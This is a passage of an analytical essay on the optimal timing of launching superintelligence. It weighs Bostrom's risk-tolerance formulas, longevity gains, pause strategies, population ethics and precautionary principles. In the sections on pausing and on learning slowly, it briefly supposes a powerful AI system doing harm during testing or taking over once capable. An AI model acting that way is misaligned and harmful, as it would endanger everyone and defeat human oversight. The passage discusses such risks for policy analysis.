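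The table applies Bostrom's formula to several combinations. In the last row, people also value each year 3 percent less than the one before. Bostrom uses this discount rate in his later models, but the results in that row are not his.

| Remaining life expectancy with superintelligence | Same quality | One sixth better | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| 60 years | 33% | 43% | 67% |
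| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 52% | 72% |

If we take the 1,400 years at face value, abundance barely matters. Longer lives alone raise the limit to 97 percent, and perfect material comfort adds half a percentage point. Abundance matters more when the medical gain is small or when people care less about distant centuries. The argument for accepting a very large risk therefore depends on stopping ageing and on caring about the year 3000 nearly as much as next year.

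The subtraction from step one applies here too. Bostrom's formula keeps the quality of life without superintelligence at today's level, although ordinary growth would raise it. With 2 percent growth and a γ of 2, someone with 40 years left would have an average utility of about 6.4 even without superintelligence. Infinite wealth without longer life would then justify a risk of about 8 percent, rather than 14 percent.

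### Whether anyone can have enough years

Joy thought material needs have a limit, and someone could say the same about the need for years of life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, on which dying much before 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 makes a person little better off. Most of the 1,400 years would then add almost nothing, and the case for launching would rest on improving life before 70 and preventing early deaths.

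In a 2013 survey, *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said no, and the median ideal lifespan was 90.

Bostrom thinks such answers confuse old age with the things that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities. A person restored to full health among living friends might want to go on living. He cites a 1998 study in which Joel Tsevat and colleagues interviewed hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence against the view that people have had enough of life by 70. But people who want to survive the coming year may not want a thousand more, and no one has experienced a life that long.

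Even if additional years never become worthless, they could gradually lose value, as additional consumption does. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He represents this reluctance with a γ for years of life, separate from Jones's γ for consumption, and takes 0.26 as a typical value from health economics. In the simple comparison of 40 years with 1,400, this lowers the limit from 97 to about 93 percent. Adding the 3 percent discount rate lowers it to about 35 percent, which still allows a large gamble.

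### The critics and Bostrom's answers

Bostrom's paper adopts a *person-affecting view*, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. He leaves the *impersonal view*, which also counts people who would exist only under some choices, for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this restriction striking because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the far future. He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then, if anyone objects, disown it as a mere calculation. He argues that researchers are responsible for which questions they answer first.

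Häggström's other main objection is that the paper counts people's wellbeing but largely ignores their preferences. He suspects that the average person would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but the Pew results make it plausible that many people would not accept much risk to live that long. He also criticises Bostrom for leaving out consent, an objection that applies to any gamble with other people's lives.

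In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit listed some preferences that a count of life-years misses. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit added that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes and has a planner make the decision.

Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that philosophers can learn something by working out the parts one at a time. He said that the patient in the surgery example still decides, but that an analysis of the odds can inform the decision. He pointed out that concern for family can favour haste as well as delay, because people love their parents as well as their children.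 He agreed that wanting the world not to end needs its own analysis, and said that he had "lamely" set this aside.

That omission is serious because the surgery analogy fails when the risk is extinction. When an operation kills a patient, the patient's children and everything else the patient cared about can survive, but if superintelligence kills everyone, none of that survives. Even someone with no interest in abstract future generations could care a great deal about this difference.

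Bostrom notes that his formula also works if "risk" means the expected share of the population that dies. Another participant pointed out that the formula, like Jones's planner, therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain horrible, but it leaves survivors, so anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first is worse.

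In reply, Bostrom denied that he was offering 97 percent as an acceptable risk. Given its assumptions, the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level. It leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years, which he considers elsewhere in the paper, and he says that even his more elaborate models do not support any particular policy alone. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even when the expected outcomes match. This answers the charge that he recommends a 97 percent gamble, but the difficulty remains for anyone who wants to use the formula as a guide, because it gives the same result for both bargains.

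One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on any decent chance of immortality, since they too were going to die. This overstates the case if the chance was tiny, because the formula requires at least a 3 percent chance of success. But under the formula, a generation in 1900 with a 10 percent chance would have had to take the gamble, and most likely nobody would be alive today.

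Other participants doubted that people care much about humanity's long-run future. They cited falling birth rates and a survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), in which most people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But more people judged it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. A person can also care less about future people than about living ones and still care whether future people exist.

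The formula also assumes that nothing worse than death can happen. Some commenters worried that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to do so if they had machines, although people can be cruel without an economic motive. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the limit would fall from 97 to about 49 percent.

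### Longer lives by other means

A safe way to extend life would weaken the case for a dangerous one, just as ordinary growth weakens the case for gambling for wealth. Bostrom's paper includes scenarios in which death rates fall before anyone launches superintelligence, and he finds that this favours waiting longer. Commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such a fall is. He answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

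Recent drug trials give some support to that hope. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested a drug that Insilico Medicine had developed using AI to help choose both the biological target and the molecule. They gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients with a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 less. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug would help anyone live longer.

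Other results have been less encouraging. In May 2025 the company Recursion stopped developing its most advanced drug, for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after early signs of benefit did not last. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. Only about 40 percent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the industry's usual rate, and the sample was small. So far, AI seems better at producing promising molecules than at predicting which of them will help patients.

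Curing diseases one at a time would not lengthen life very much. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because people saved from cancer soon die of something else. Larger gains require treatments for ageing itself. Gkioni and colleagues (2025) gave mice two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, which together lengthened their lives by roughly 30 percent. Results in people are much weaker. In the PEARL trial (Moel and colleagues, 2025), volunteers took low doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce abdominal fat, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. In January 2026 the company Life Biosciences said that American regulators had cleared the first human trial of a therapy meant to return old cells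 to a younger state. The trial will begin with the eye and will first test safety.

The ordinary rise in life expectancy is slowing in rich countries. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast that, in 23 of these countries, no generation born between 1939 and 2000 will live to 100 on average. Their forecasts extrapolate from past trends, so they would miss a breakthrough, but they give little reason to expect one.

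The same slow biology may also hold back superintelligence. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a forum post, argues that language models succeeded because the internet supplied billions of examples and users could judge the output within seconds. No comparable data exist for the human body, and a treatment's effects on ageing take years or decades to appear. The author thinks spending the money directly on longevity research would bring results sooner. A commenter replied that superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on tissue samples, test treatments on short-lived animals and perhaps simulate the body. The author called this wildly speculative, which it is, although nobody has seen research done by minds far better than ours.

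Doubts of this kind lower Bostrom's limit less than one might expect, because the possible gain is so large that even a small chance of it raises the average considerably. If superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with 40, the average is 176 years and the limit is still 77 percent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the limit falls to about 25 percent.

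For the same reason, even a small chance of gaining much longer lives safely is valuable. Suppose ordinary research will stop ageing in 50 years. At Bostrom's death rates, 29 percent of people now alive would live to benefit, and average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence would be about 430 years rather than 40. The limit would drop from 97 to 69 percent, or to 51 percent if the cure took 30 years. Even a one-in-five chance of a cure in 50 years would add almost 80 years to average life expectancy without superintelligence, about twice what people have left now.

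## Step five: compare acting now with waiting

Jones's model of a single decision and Bostrom's simplest model both compare taking the risk now with never taking it. In practice, a society that declines to launch a dangerous technology this year can usually launch it later, and researchers can use the time to make it safer. But people go without the benefit in the meantime, and some die before it arrives. Taking the risk now can therefore be better than never taking it, but worse than waiting. Someone who would accept a 20 percent risk of extinction rather than give up a technology forever should probably still wait a year if that would cut the risk to 15 percent.

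### When to stop waiting

The simplest rule comes from a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises. Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence would protect humanity from every other threat. Until someone launches it, humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction from threats such as engineered plagues or nuclear war. The launch carries its own risk, which falls as safety research advances. The aim is for humanity to survive both risks.

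Let λ be the background risk per year and p the risk of launching now. Another year of waiting lowers p. But there is a probability λ that humanity dies out during that year and loses its 1 − p chance of a successful launch. Waiting helps as long as

yearly fall in p > λ × (1 − p).

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today, research cuts it by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting the first year lowers the launch risk by 2 percentage points. The background risk during that year lowers the chance of success by only 0.08 points (0.1 percent of 80 percent), so waiting is clearly better. After about 30 years, the launch risk is down to 1 percent. Another year of research would then raise the chance of success by only 0.1 points, and the background risk would lower it by about the same amount, so it is better to launch then than to keep waiting.

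If the launch risk falls by a steady proportion r each year, the stopping point is

p = λ/(λ + r).

The stopping point depends heavily on whose survival λ describes. By the same formula, a government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war should launch the technology at a risk of 9 percent rather than 1 percent. If several governments can launch it, the one that feels most threatened is likely to go first, at nine times the risk that would be best for humanity.

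### Waiting for wealth

Binder's rule counts only survival, so it ignores what people lose by getting rich later. We can estimate that loss by adding a launch risk that falls over time to Jones's utility curves, with his discount rate of 2 percent and ordinary growth of 2 percent. The results below are not Jones's own, and they leave out background risk.

Suppose γ is 2, the technology would make everyone infinitely rich, and the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Without the technology, utility in the first year is 6, one unit below the ceiling of 7, and ordinary growth narrows the gap each year after that. The planner should wait about 25 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 1.4 percent. Under logarithmic utility, if the technology multiplies consumption by 55 whenever it arrives, the planner should wait about 12 years and launch at a risk of about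 6 percent.

When the only alternative was permanent refusal, infinite wealth justified a risk of up to 7 percent with γ at 2. The option to wait cuts that limit to less than 2 percent, because the planner now compares today's launch with a safer one later. People who already have plenty lose little by waiting for more. The very poor lose much more, and these curves describe them badly, but a society that waits can spend the 25 years on vaccines, transfers and other safe ways of helping them.

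### Waiting for longer lives

Delay is much more expensive if the technology would stop ageing. On Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years, about 2.5 percent of people now alive die each year. In Binder's formula, putting 2.5 percent in place of 0.1 raises the stopping point from 1 percent to 20 percent. Bostrom's own version also counts the years people live before the launch. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, people now alive gain the most expected years by launching once the risk has fallen to

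(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The second column of this table applies that formula, and the waiting times come from Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch at or below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
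| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Early launches are best at both ends of the table, where safety research is either very fast or very slow. Very fast research removes most of the danger within a year or two, while very slow research achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. At a launch risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point of risk. During that year, 2.5 percent of people die. They would have had an even chance of surviving the launch, so their deaths represent a loss of about 1.25 points.

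The longest waits fall in between, and even most of these last less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high. This is because doubling the initial risk lengthens a wait only by the time research needs to halve the risk, which is one year if the risk falls by half each year and about six and a half years if it falls by a tenth a year.

Discounting makes people more willing to wait here, because those who care less about gaining distant centuries of life have less reason to risk the years they already have. If the launch risk is 50 percent and safety improves by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If safety never improves, the best plan becomes never launching. But discounting hardly matters when safety improves quickly, because the waits are short anyway.

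These models represent abundance as a better quality of life after the launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year and the same 3 percent discount rate, people should wait 11.3 years if a year of life after the launch is only as good as one now, but 6.7 years if it is twice as good. If the improvement is large enough, discounting even becomes a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

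This can justify only so much haste. In the same example, Bostrom's formulas imply a launch at 15 percent risk if life gets no better, 25 percent if it gets twice as good and 34 percent if it gets infinitely good. When the choice was between now and never, the first two figures were 44 and 72 percent. Once the improvement is large enough, the time before the launch adds little value by comparison, so people should maximise their chance of living to enjoy the improvement. That chance stays the same however much better life becomes.

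Launching at the recommended time would still be very risky. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by 5 percent of its current level. Under Bostrom's formula without discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the chance that everyone dies is still 32 percent. Another 50 years of work at the same rate would bring the risk down to about 2.5 percent, but by then about 70 percent of the people who could have benefited from the earlier launch would be dead. The earlier launch scores better because the formula gives no weight to anybody born later.

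Nobody knows today's launch risk or how fast it will fall, and Bostrom deliberately includes extreme values, so his results support almost any answer, including "never". His qualitative finding is more useful. For people now alive, a very long delay makes sense only if the danger is very great and safety research is slow but not hopeless, or if other medicine improves enough that waiting is no longer so deadly. In his example, if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90 percent within five years, people could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of death than they now face in ten.

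### A short pause at the end

A year of safety research may achieve more at some times than at others. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which results will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress just after someone builds the system, followed by diminishing returns.

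In his main scenarios, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for the year after that. Together these two periods remove nearly half the danger. Over the next five years the rate is only 5 or 10 percent a year, and then it drops to 2 percent. If the system already existed and progress in the middle period were 5 percent a year, Bostrom's recommended pauses would be:

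| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause before launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% or more | 6.3 years |

The same assumptions favour hurrying until the system is built. If the system would normally take ten years to build, the launch risk starts at 20 percent, and early safety work lowers it by only 5 percent a year, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

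This plan assumes that building faster sacrifices only the safety research that people would have done in the skipped years. But a rushed project might also have worse security, less careful staff and more rivals close behind. The model also places all the danger at launch. A system powerful enough to kill everyone might be able to do harm during testing, which would make the pause itself dangerous.

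Tests can improve the decision about when to launch as well as the system itself. Bostrom models a decision-maker who thinks the launch risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent. The decision-maker tests the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the system's current chance of causing catastrophe. Just before the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent, and a fail raises it to about 64 percent. The decision-maker should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. A company that fixes its launch date in advance, or launches regardless of the test results, makes no use of this information.

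### How pauses go wrong

All of this assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. Governments and companies actually have to bring about a pause by imperfect means, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which the attempt could do harm. For example:

- A pause comes too early, so people decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Regulators add paperwork without making anything safer.
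- Development moves to secret projects, military programmes or less cooperative countries.
- Countries sign an agreement, then cheat or accuse one another of cheating.
- Computer chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps forward dangerously when it ends.
- Governments build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause.
- A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban.

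These are reasonable worries, but Bostrom attaches no probabilities to them, and they cannot all come true. A pause that collapses because everyone cheats will not also become a permanent ban. Several of the dangers also exist without a pause, since a race to build powerful AI can lead to secrecy and military control. Bostrom also mentions possible side benefits, such as more money for safety research.

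Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to become bureaucratic or permanent. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but only with strict enforcement, which brings its own dangers.

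Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, but many of the pauses he recommends last more than a year. A single company could provide the 3.6-month pause but probably not the 1.3-year one. For a close race, he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle.

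### Ten million years of delay

The advice changes if future generations count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the part of the universe people could reach, so each year of delay loses a vast amount of possible happiness. He estimated that the loss would be more than a hundred trillion potential lives per second, even if everyone had an ordinary biological body.

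He concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should maximise the chance that humanity eventually reaches this future rather than try to get there sooner. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the future could last a billion years and every year of it would be equally good. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total. Extinction would lose all of it, so a one-point cut in the risk of extinction is also worth 1 percent. Galaxies last for many billions of years, which is why the tolerable delay is even longer than ten million. (Later writers have mostly used the phrase for the waste that extinction would cause, rather than the cost of delay, according to a reference entry on *astronomical waste*.)

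The comparison assumes that happiness counts equally whenever it occurs. Even a tiny discount rate would make the distant future almost worthless. It also assumes that creating a happy person is good in itself, that the long future will be good overall, that people can reach it, and that the delay creates no dangers of its own.

The last assumption is the weakest in practice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 per year. At that rate, waiting about 8,700 years would add one percentage point of risk and cancel the benefit. If human-made dangers bring the total to 0.1 percent a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern, ten years would cancel it. The ten-million-year figure therefore accounts only for lost time, and a society with nuclear weapons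 should not expect to wait that long safely.

An older model from the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates how much extra AI risk would cancel the benefit of spending fewer years exposed to other dangers. It uses a conference survey in which the median participant put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 points from AI. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year, so bringing safe AI forward by ten years would remove about 1.6 points of other risk. Hurrying would therefore be worthwhile only if AI's own risk rose no higher than about 6.6 percent. These figures are guesses from one conference, but they suggest that even someone who worries about other catastrophes should accept very little extra AI risk for speed.

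### Whose future counts

Bostrom gives opposite advice in his two papers mainly because he counts different people in each. In the 2026 paper he takes the person-affecting view, while the argument about ten million years depends on the impersonal view, under which people who may never exist also count.

The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the person-affecting view by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This view fits many ordinary judgements. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child they never have, even if that child would have been happy. A person who never exists cannot complain, but a woman with cancer can complain if researchers abandon a treatment that would have saved her.

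A problem arises when a choice affects who will be born, as most large choices do. Suppose a country adopts an energy policy that will poison its water in two hundred years. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, so after a few generations almost everyone alive exists only because of it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. It still seems wrong, but it is hard to explain why on a strict person-affecting view.

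Derek Parfit, who did the most to develop this puzzle, also asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and the third was much greater than that between the first and the second, because the survivors of the second could rebuild and civilisation might last for millions of years. The impersonal view explains this easily. But it seems to imply that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives, which Parfit called repugnant. It could also require billions of living people to forgo a cure for ageing in return for a tiny improvement in the odds for people who may never exist.

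The choice of view greatly affects how long to wait. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, people now alive should wait about eight months and launch at a risk of 19 percent. By Binder's rule, humanity as a whole should wait about 30 years and launch at a risk of 1 percent, although more than half the people now alive would die in the meantime. The gap shrinks when safety research is very fast. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, the wait is 1.3 years by Bostrom's formula and less than three years by Binder's rule.

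Most people probably hold a view between these two. Suppose the people now alive were moderately concerned for the future and would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the same example, under Bostrom's formula, they could wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months, which would cut the launch risk by about two-thirds, from 19 percent to about 6.

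Material abundance makes little difference to the best time to launch under either view. For people who care mainly about humanity's long-run future, getting rich 30 years sooner is trivial beside a future that could last billions of years. For those who care only about people now alive, the main reason to hurry is that people are dying. To favour an early launch for the sake of cheap goods, a person would have to give little weight to future generations and think that extra wealth improves life a great deal.

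### Adopting slowly in order to learn

So far, the reason for waiting has been to allow time for safety research. Another reason to go slowly, given by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), is that people may not yet know whether a technology is dangerous. In their model, a new technology such as generative AI raises productivity in many sectors but may also turn out to allow serious misuse. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

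A sector that waits can still adopt the technology later, but adoption may be irreversible. It is therefore best to start slowly, where mistakes would do the least damage, and speed up if the technology proves safe. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 27 percent after 10 years without a disaster, and to about 12 percent after 20.

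Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth, if the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity. Companies will adopt it too quickly if they do not pay for all the harm they cause. The same rule for every sector helps but is usually not enough, because the danger is greater in some sectors than in others.

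Learning of this kind works best for disasters that people survive. Hospitals can learn from a bank that adopts a faulty AI system, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. People also learn little from years without incident before a launch if the danger arises only when the system becomes powerful enough to take over. The case for learning slowly is therefore strongest for ordinary misuse of AI. For the extinction risk, people would need tests that detect the danger before it becomes uncontrollable.

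### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth could make humanity safer, first because it shortens the time a society spends at dangerous levels of technology. Suppose a society has to pass through a century in which the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, after which better technology makes it safe. Its total risk is about 10 percent. If it develops twice as fast, it gets through the same stages in 50 years, and the total falls to about 5 percent. If it stops halfway, the yearly risk never ends and a catastrophe is eventually certain. They compare stopping to sending the world back to 1924 over and over. Each replay would bring another round of nuclear standoffs, and eventually one would end badly.

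But new technology might keep making the world more dangerous. Their second point is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their main model, the yearly risk is proportional to

A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. They give up the rest for the sake of safety, either by spending it on protection or by doing without dangerous products. Better technology raises the risk, and a lower x reduces it.

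While people are poor, an extra dollar of consumption is so valuable that they sacrifice nothing for safety, and existential risk rises with technology. As they get richer, further consumption matters less and survival matters more, so they give up a growing share of what they could consume to make themselves safer. The risk then peaks and declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution.

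Two conditions have to hold. First, β must be greater than α, meaning a society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and devoting all its growth to safety. Second, γ must be above 1, or the risk will not fall fast enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. The same condition puts a ceiling on the value of wealth, so people who think abundance can improve life without limit cannot use this model to argue that humanity will become safe.

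In the paper's numerical example, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2 percent a year and today's yearly risk is about 0.1 percent. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent a year, because people use the rest of their growing capacity to make themselves safer. A sudden jump ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

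The jump raises the chance of survival only slightly, multiplying it by about 1.011. Even if we accept the whole model, a technology that produced this jump would do more harm than good unless its own extinction risk were below about 1.1 percent.

The argument also assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the benefit of speed may shrink or reverse if governments don't, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from adequate. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so faster technology gets ahead of them and can reduce the chance of survival to zero. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the broader idea that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger, and complains that people who believe it have rarely given strong arguments. He criticised an earlier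 version of this model, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think they have answered him in the current one.

Another problem is that some dangers come from developing a technology, not from living with it. If each new invention has a fixed chance of killing everyone, making the inventions sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping before the most dangerous ones lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speed can raise or lower this kind of risk, depending on whether several inventions at once are more dangerous than the same inventions in sequence. Binder's launch risk and the AI risks in Jones's models are both of this kind.

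Their case for speed is also about technology in general, not about launching the most dangerous technology first. They say strict regulation of risky technologies is one of the main ways growth makes people safer. A society could grow quickly through safer inventions and still adopt the uncertain ones slowly, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. After 35 years of 2 percent growth, its people would be twice as rich. On Jones's curve with γ at 2, a year of life would then be worth 13 years of consumption instead of six, so they would have good reason to insist on a safer launch than people would accept today.

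## Step six: ask who gains, who bears the risk and who agreed

The calculations so far add up everyone's gains and losses and let an imaginary planner act on the total. But a software engineer in California, a pensioner in Italy and a hungry child in Niger would all face the same chance of extinction while gaining very different amounts from the technology. Hardly anyone would have a say in whether it gets built. Many philosophers think a good total cannot make up for unequal gains and a lack of consent. Some distrust the total itself, because nobody knows the probabilities that go into it.

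### Choosing by the worst outcome

*Maximin* is a rule for deciding without probabilities by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is far too cautious as a general rule, and the philosopher John Rawls, who defended it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), meant it only for special circumstances. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) explains that Rawls thought it suited people who cannot assign probabilities, who face outcomes they could hardly accept, and who care "very little, if anything" for gains above what the cautious choice would secure.

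Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a principle for regulators in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Suppose one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and another will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second. Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the threat be realistic, so that people need not guard against every disaster they can imagine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he saw buying insurance as an everyday example. He also applied the principle to climate change, because he thought the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

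Joy's case against nanotechnology nearly fits these conditions. Hardly anyone could accept extinction, Joy had only guesses about its probability, and his remark about a limit to material needs comes close to the condition about caring little for gains. Much of the dispute over abundance is about whether that condition holds, and for whom.

On Jones's curve with γ at 2, even infinite wealth would add little to what ordinary growth provides, so the average American roughly meets the condition of caring little for what they would gain, though not under logarithmic utility. The condition fails on any sensible curve for someone living on $1.50 a day or a patient whom the technology might cure. When More and Kurzweil answered Joy by pointing to starvation and cancer, they were in effect denying that such people meet the condition.

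The cautious choice also has to secure a minimum that people can accept. A child who will die of malnutrition has no such minimum. Refusing the technology does not secure one for anyone else either, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague could still kill everyone. If extinction is the worst outcome of both options, maximin cannot choose between them. A defender could reply that extinction is less likely without the technology, but that reply relies on probabilities, which maximin is not supposed to use.

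The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition about gains differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The condition could then hold even for hungry people, however much they want food. But the principle would no longer give a reason to think that abundance cannot outweigh the risk, because that would be one of its assumptions.

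Another rule, *minimax regret*, also works without probabilities but gives some weight to lost gains. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have, and the rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret. If logarithmic utility is 10 for a 55-fold gain, 7 for ordinary growth and zero for extinction, building a deadly technology causes a regret of 7 and refusing a safe one causes a regret of 3, so the rule favours refusal. On Bostrom's figures for longer lives, a deadly launch loses 40 years per person, while refusing a safe one loses 1,360, so the rule favours building. With two options like these, the rule gives the same answer as assuming an even chance of extinction, so a person who thinks the chance is much lower has no reason to follow it.

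### What precaution costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised precautionary principles for two decades. The strictest ones put the burden of proof on anyone who creates a possible risk. In the abstract of *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls this demand "literally paralyzing", because inaction also creates risks, so the principle forbids it too.

Gardiner's principle avoids that problem by applying only under strict conditions. Sunstein objects that it may be trivial. If people can escape a catastrophe by giving up something they hardly value, they obviously should, but regulators seldom get such easy choices. He writes that ruling out the worst that AI could do would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He does not separate the money from the health, though on most of the curves considered here the case for taking a large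 risk depends on the gains in health.

He rejects the common objection that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely afraid of risk. That would be true if people knew the odds and ignored them, but the rule is for people who do not know the odds. He doubts, however, that regulators often know so little. They can usually give a range, and a range may be enough. For example, when γ is 2, the limit on acceptable risk for infinite wealth is about 7 percent, so the decision stays open only if the range includes 7 percent. Someone who is sure that the risk is between 1 and 5 percent can approve the technology, and someone who is sure that it is between 10 and 30 percent can refuse it.

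For catastrophes, Sunstein is willing to consider a narrower rule, the *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which would give very bad outcomes some extra weight, but not unlimited weight. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. A technology that might bring $2 billion a year and might lose $10 million should probably go ahead, although maximin would ban it. An extinction penalty, like the K in step three, is one way to apply the rule.

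Some reasons for caution would remain even with better forecasts. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes dislike of unknown probabilities from the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Someone who holds the second view could refuse a gamble that looks good on average even if they knew the risk was 5 percent.

### More's alternative

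After his dispute with Joy, More proposed a rival to the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts with the claim that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, "even critical", to humanity. More argues that decision-makers should count the harm from restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and keep safety measures in proportion to the size and probability of the danger.

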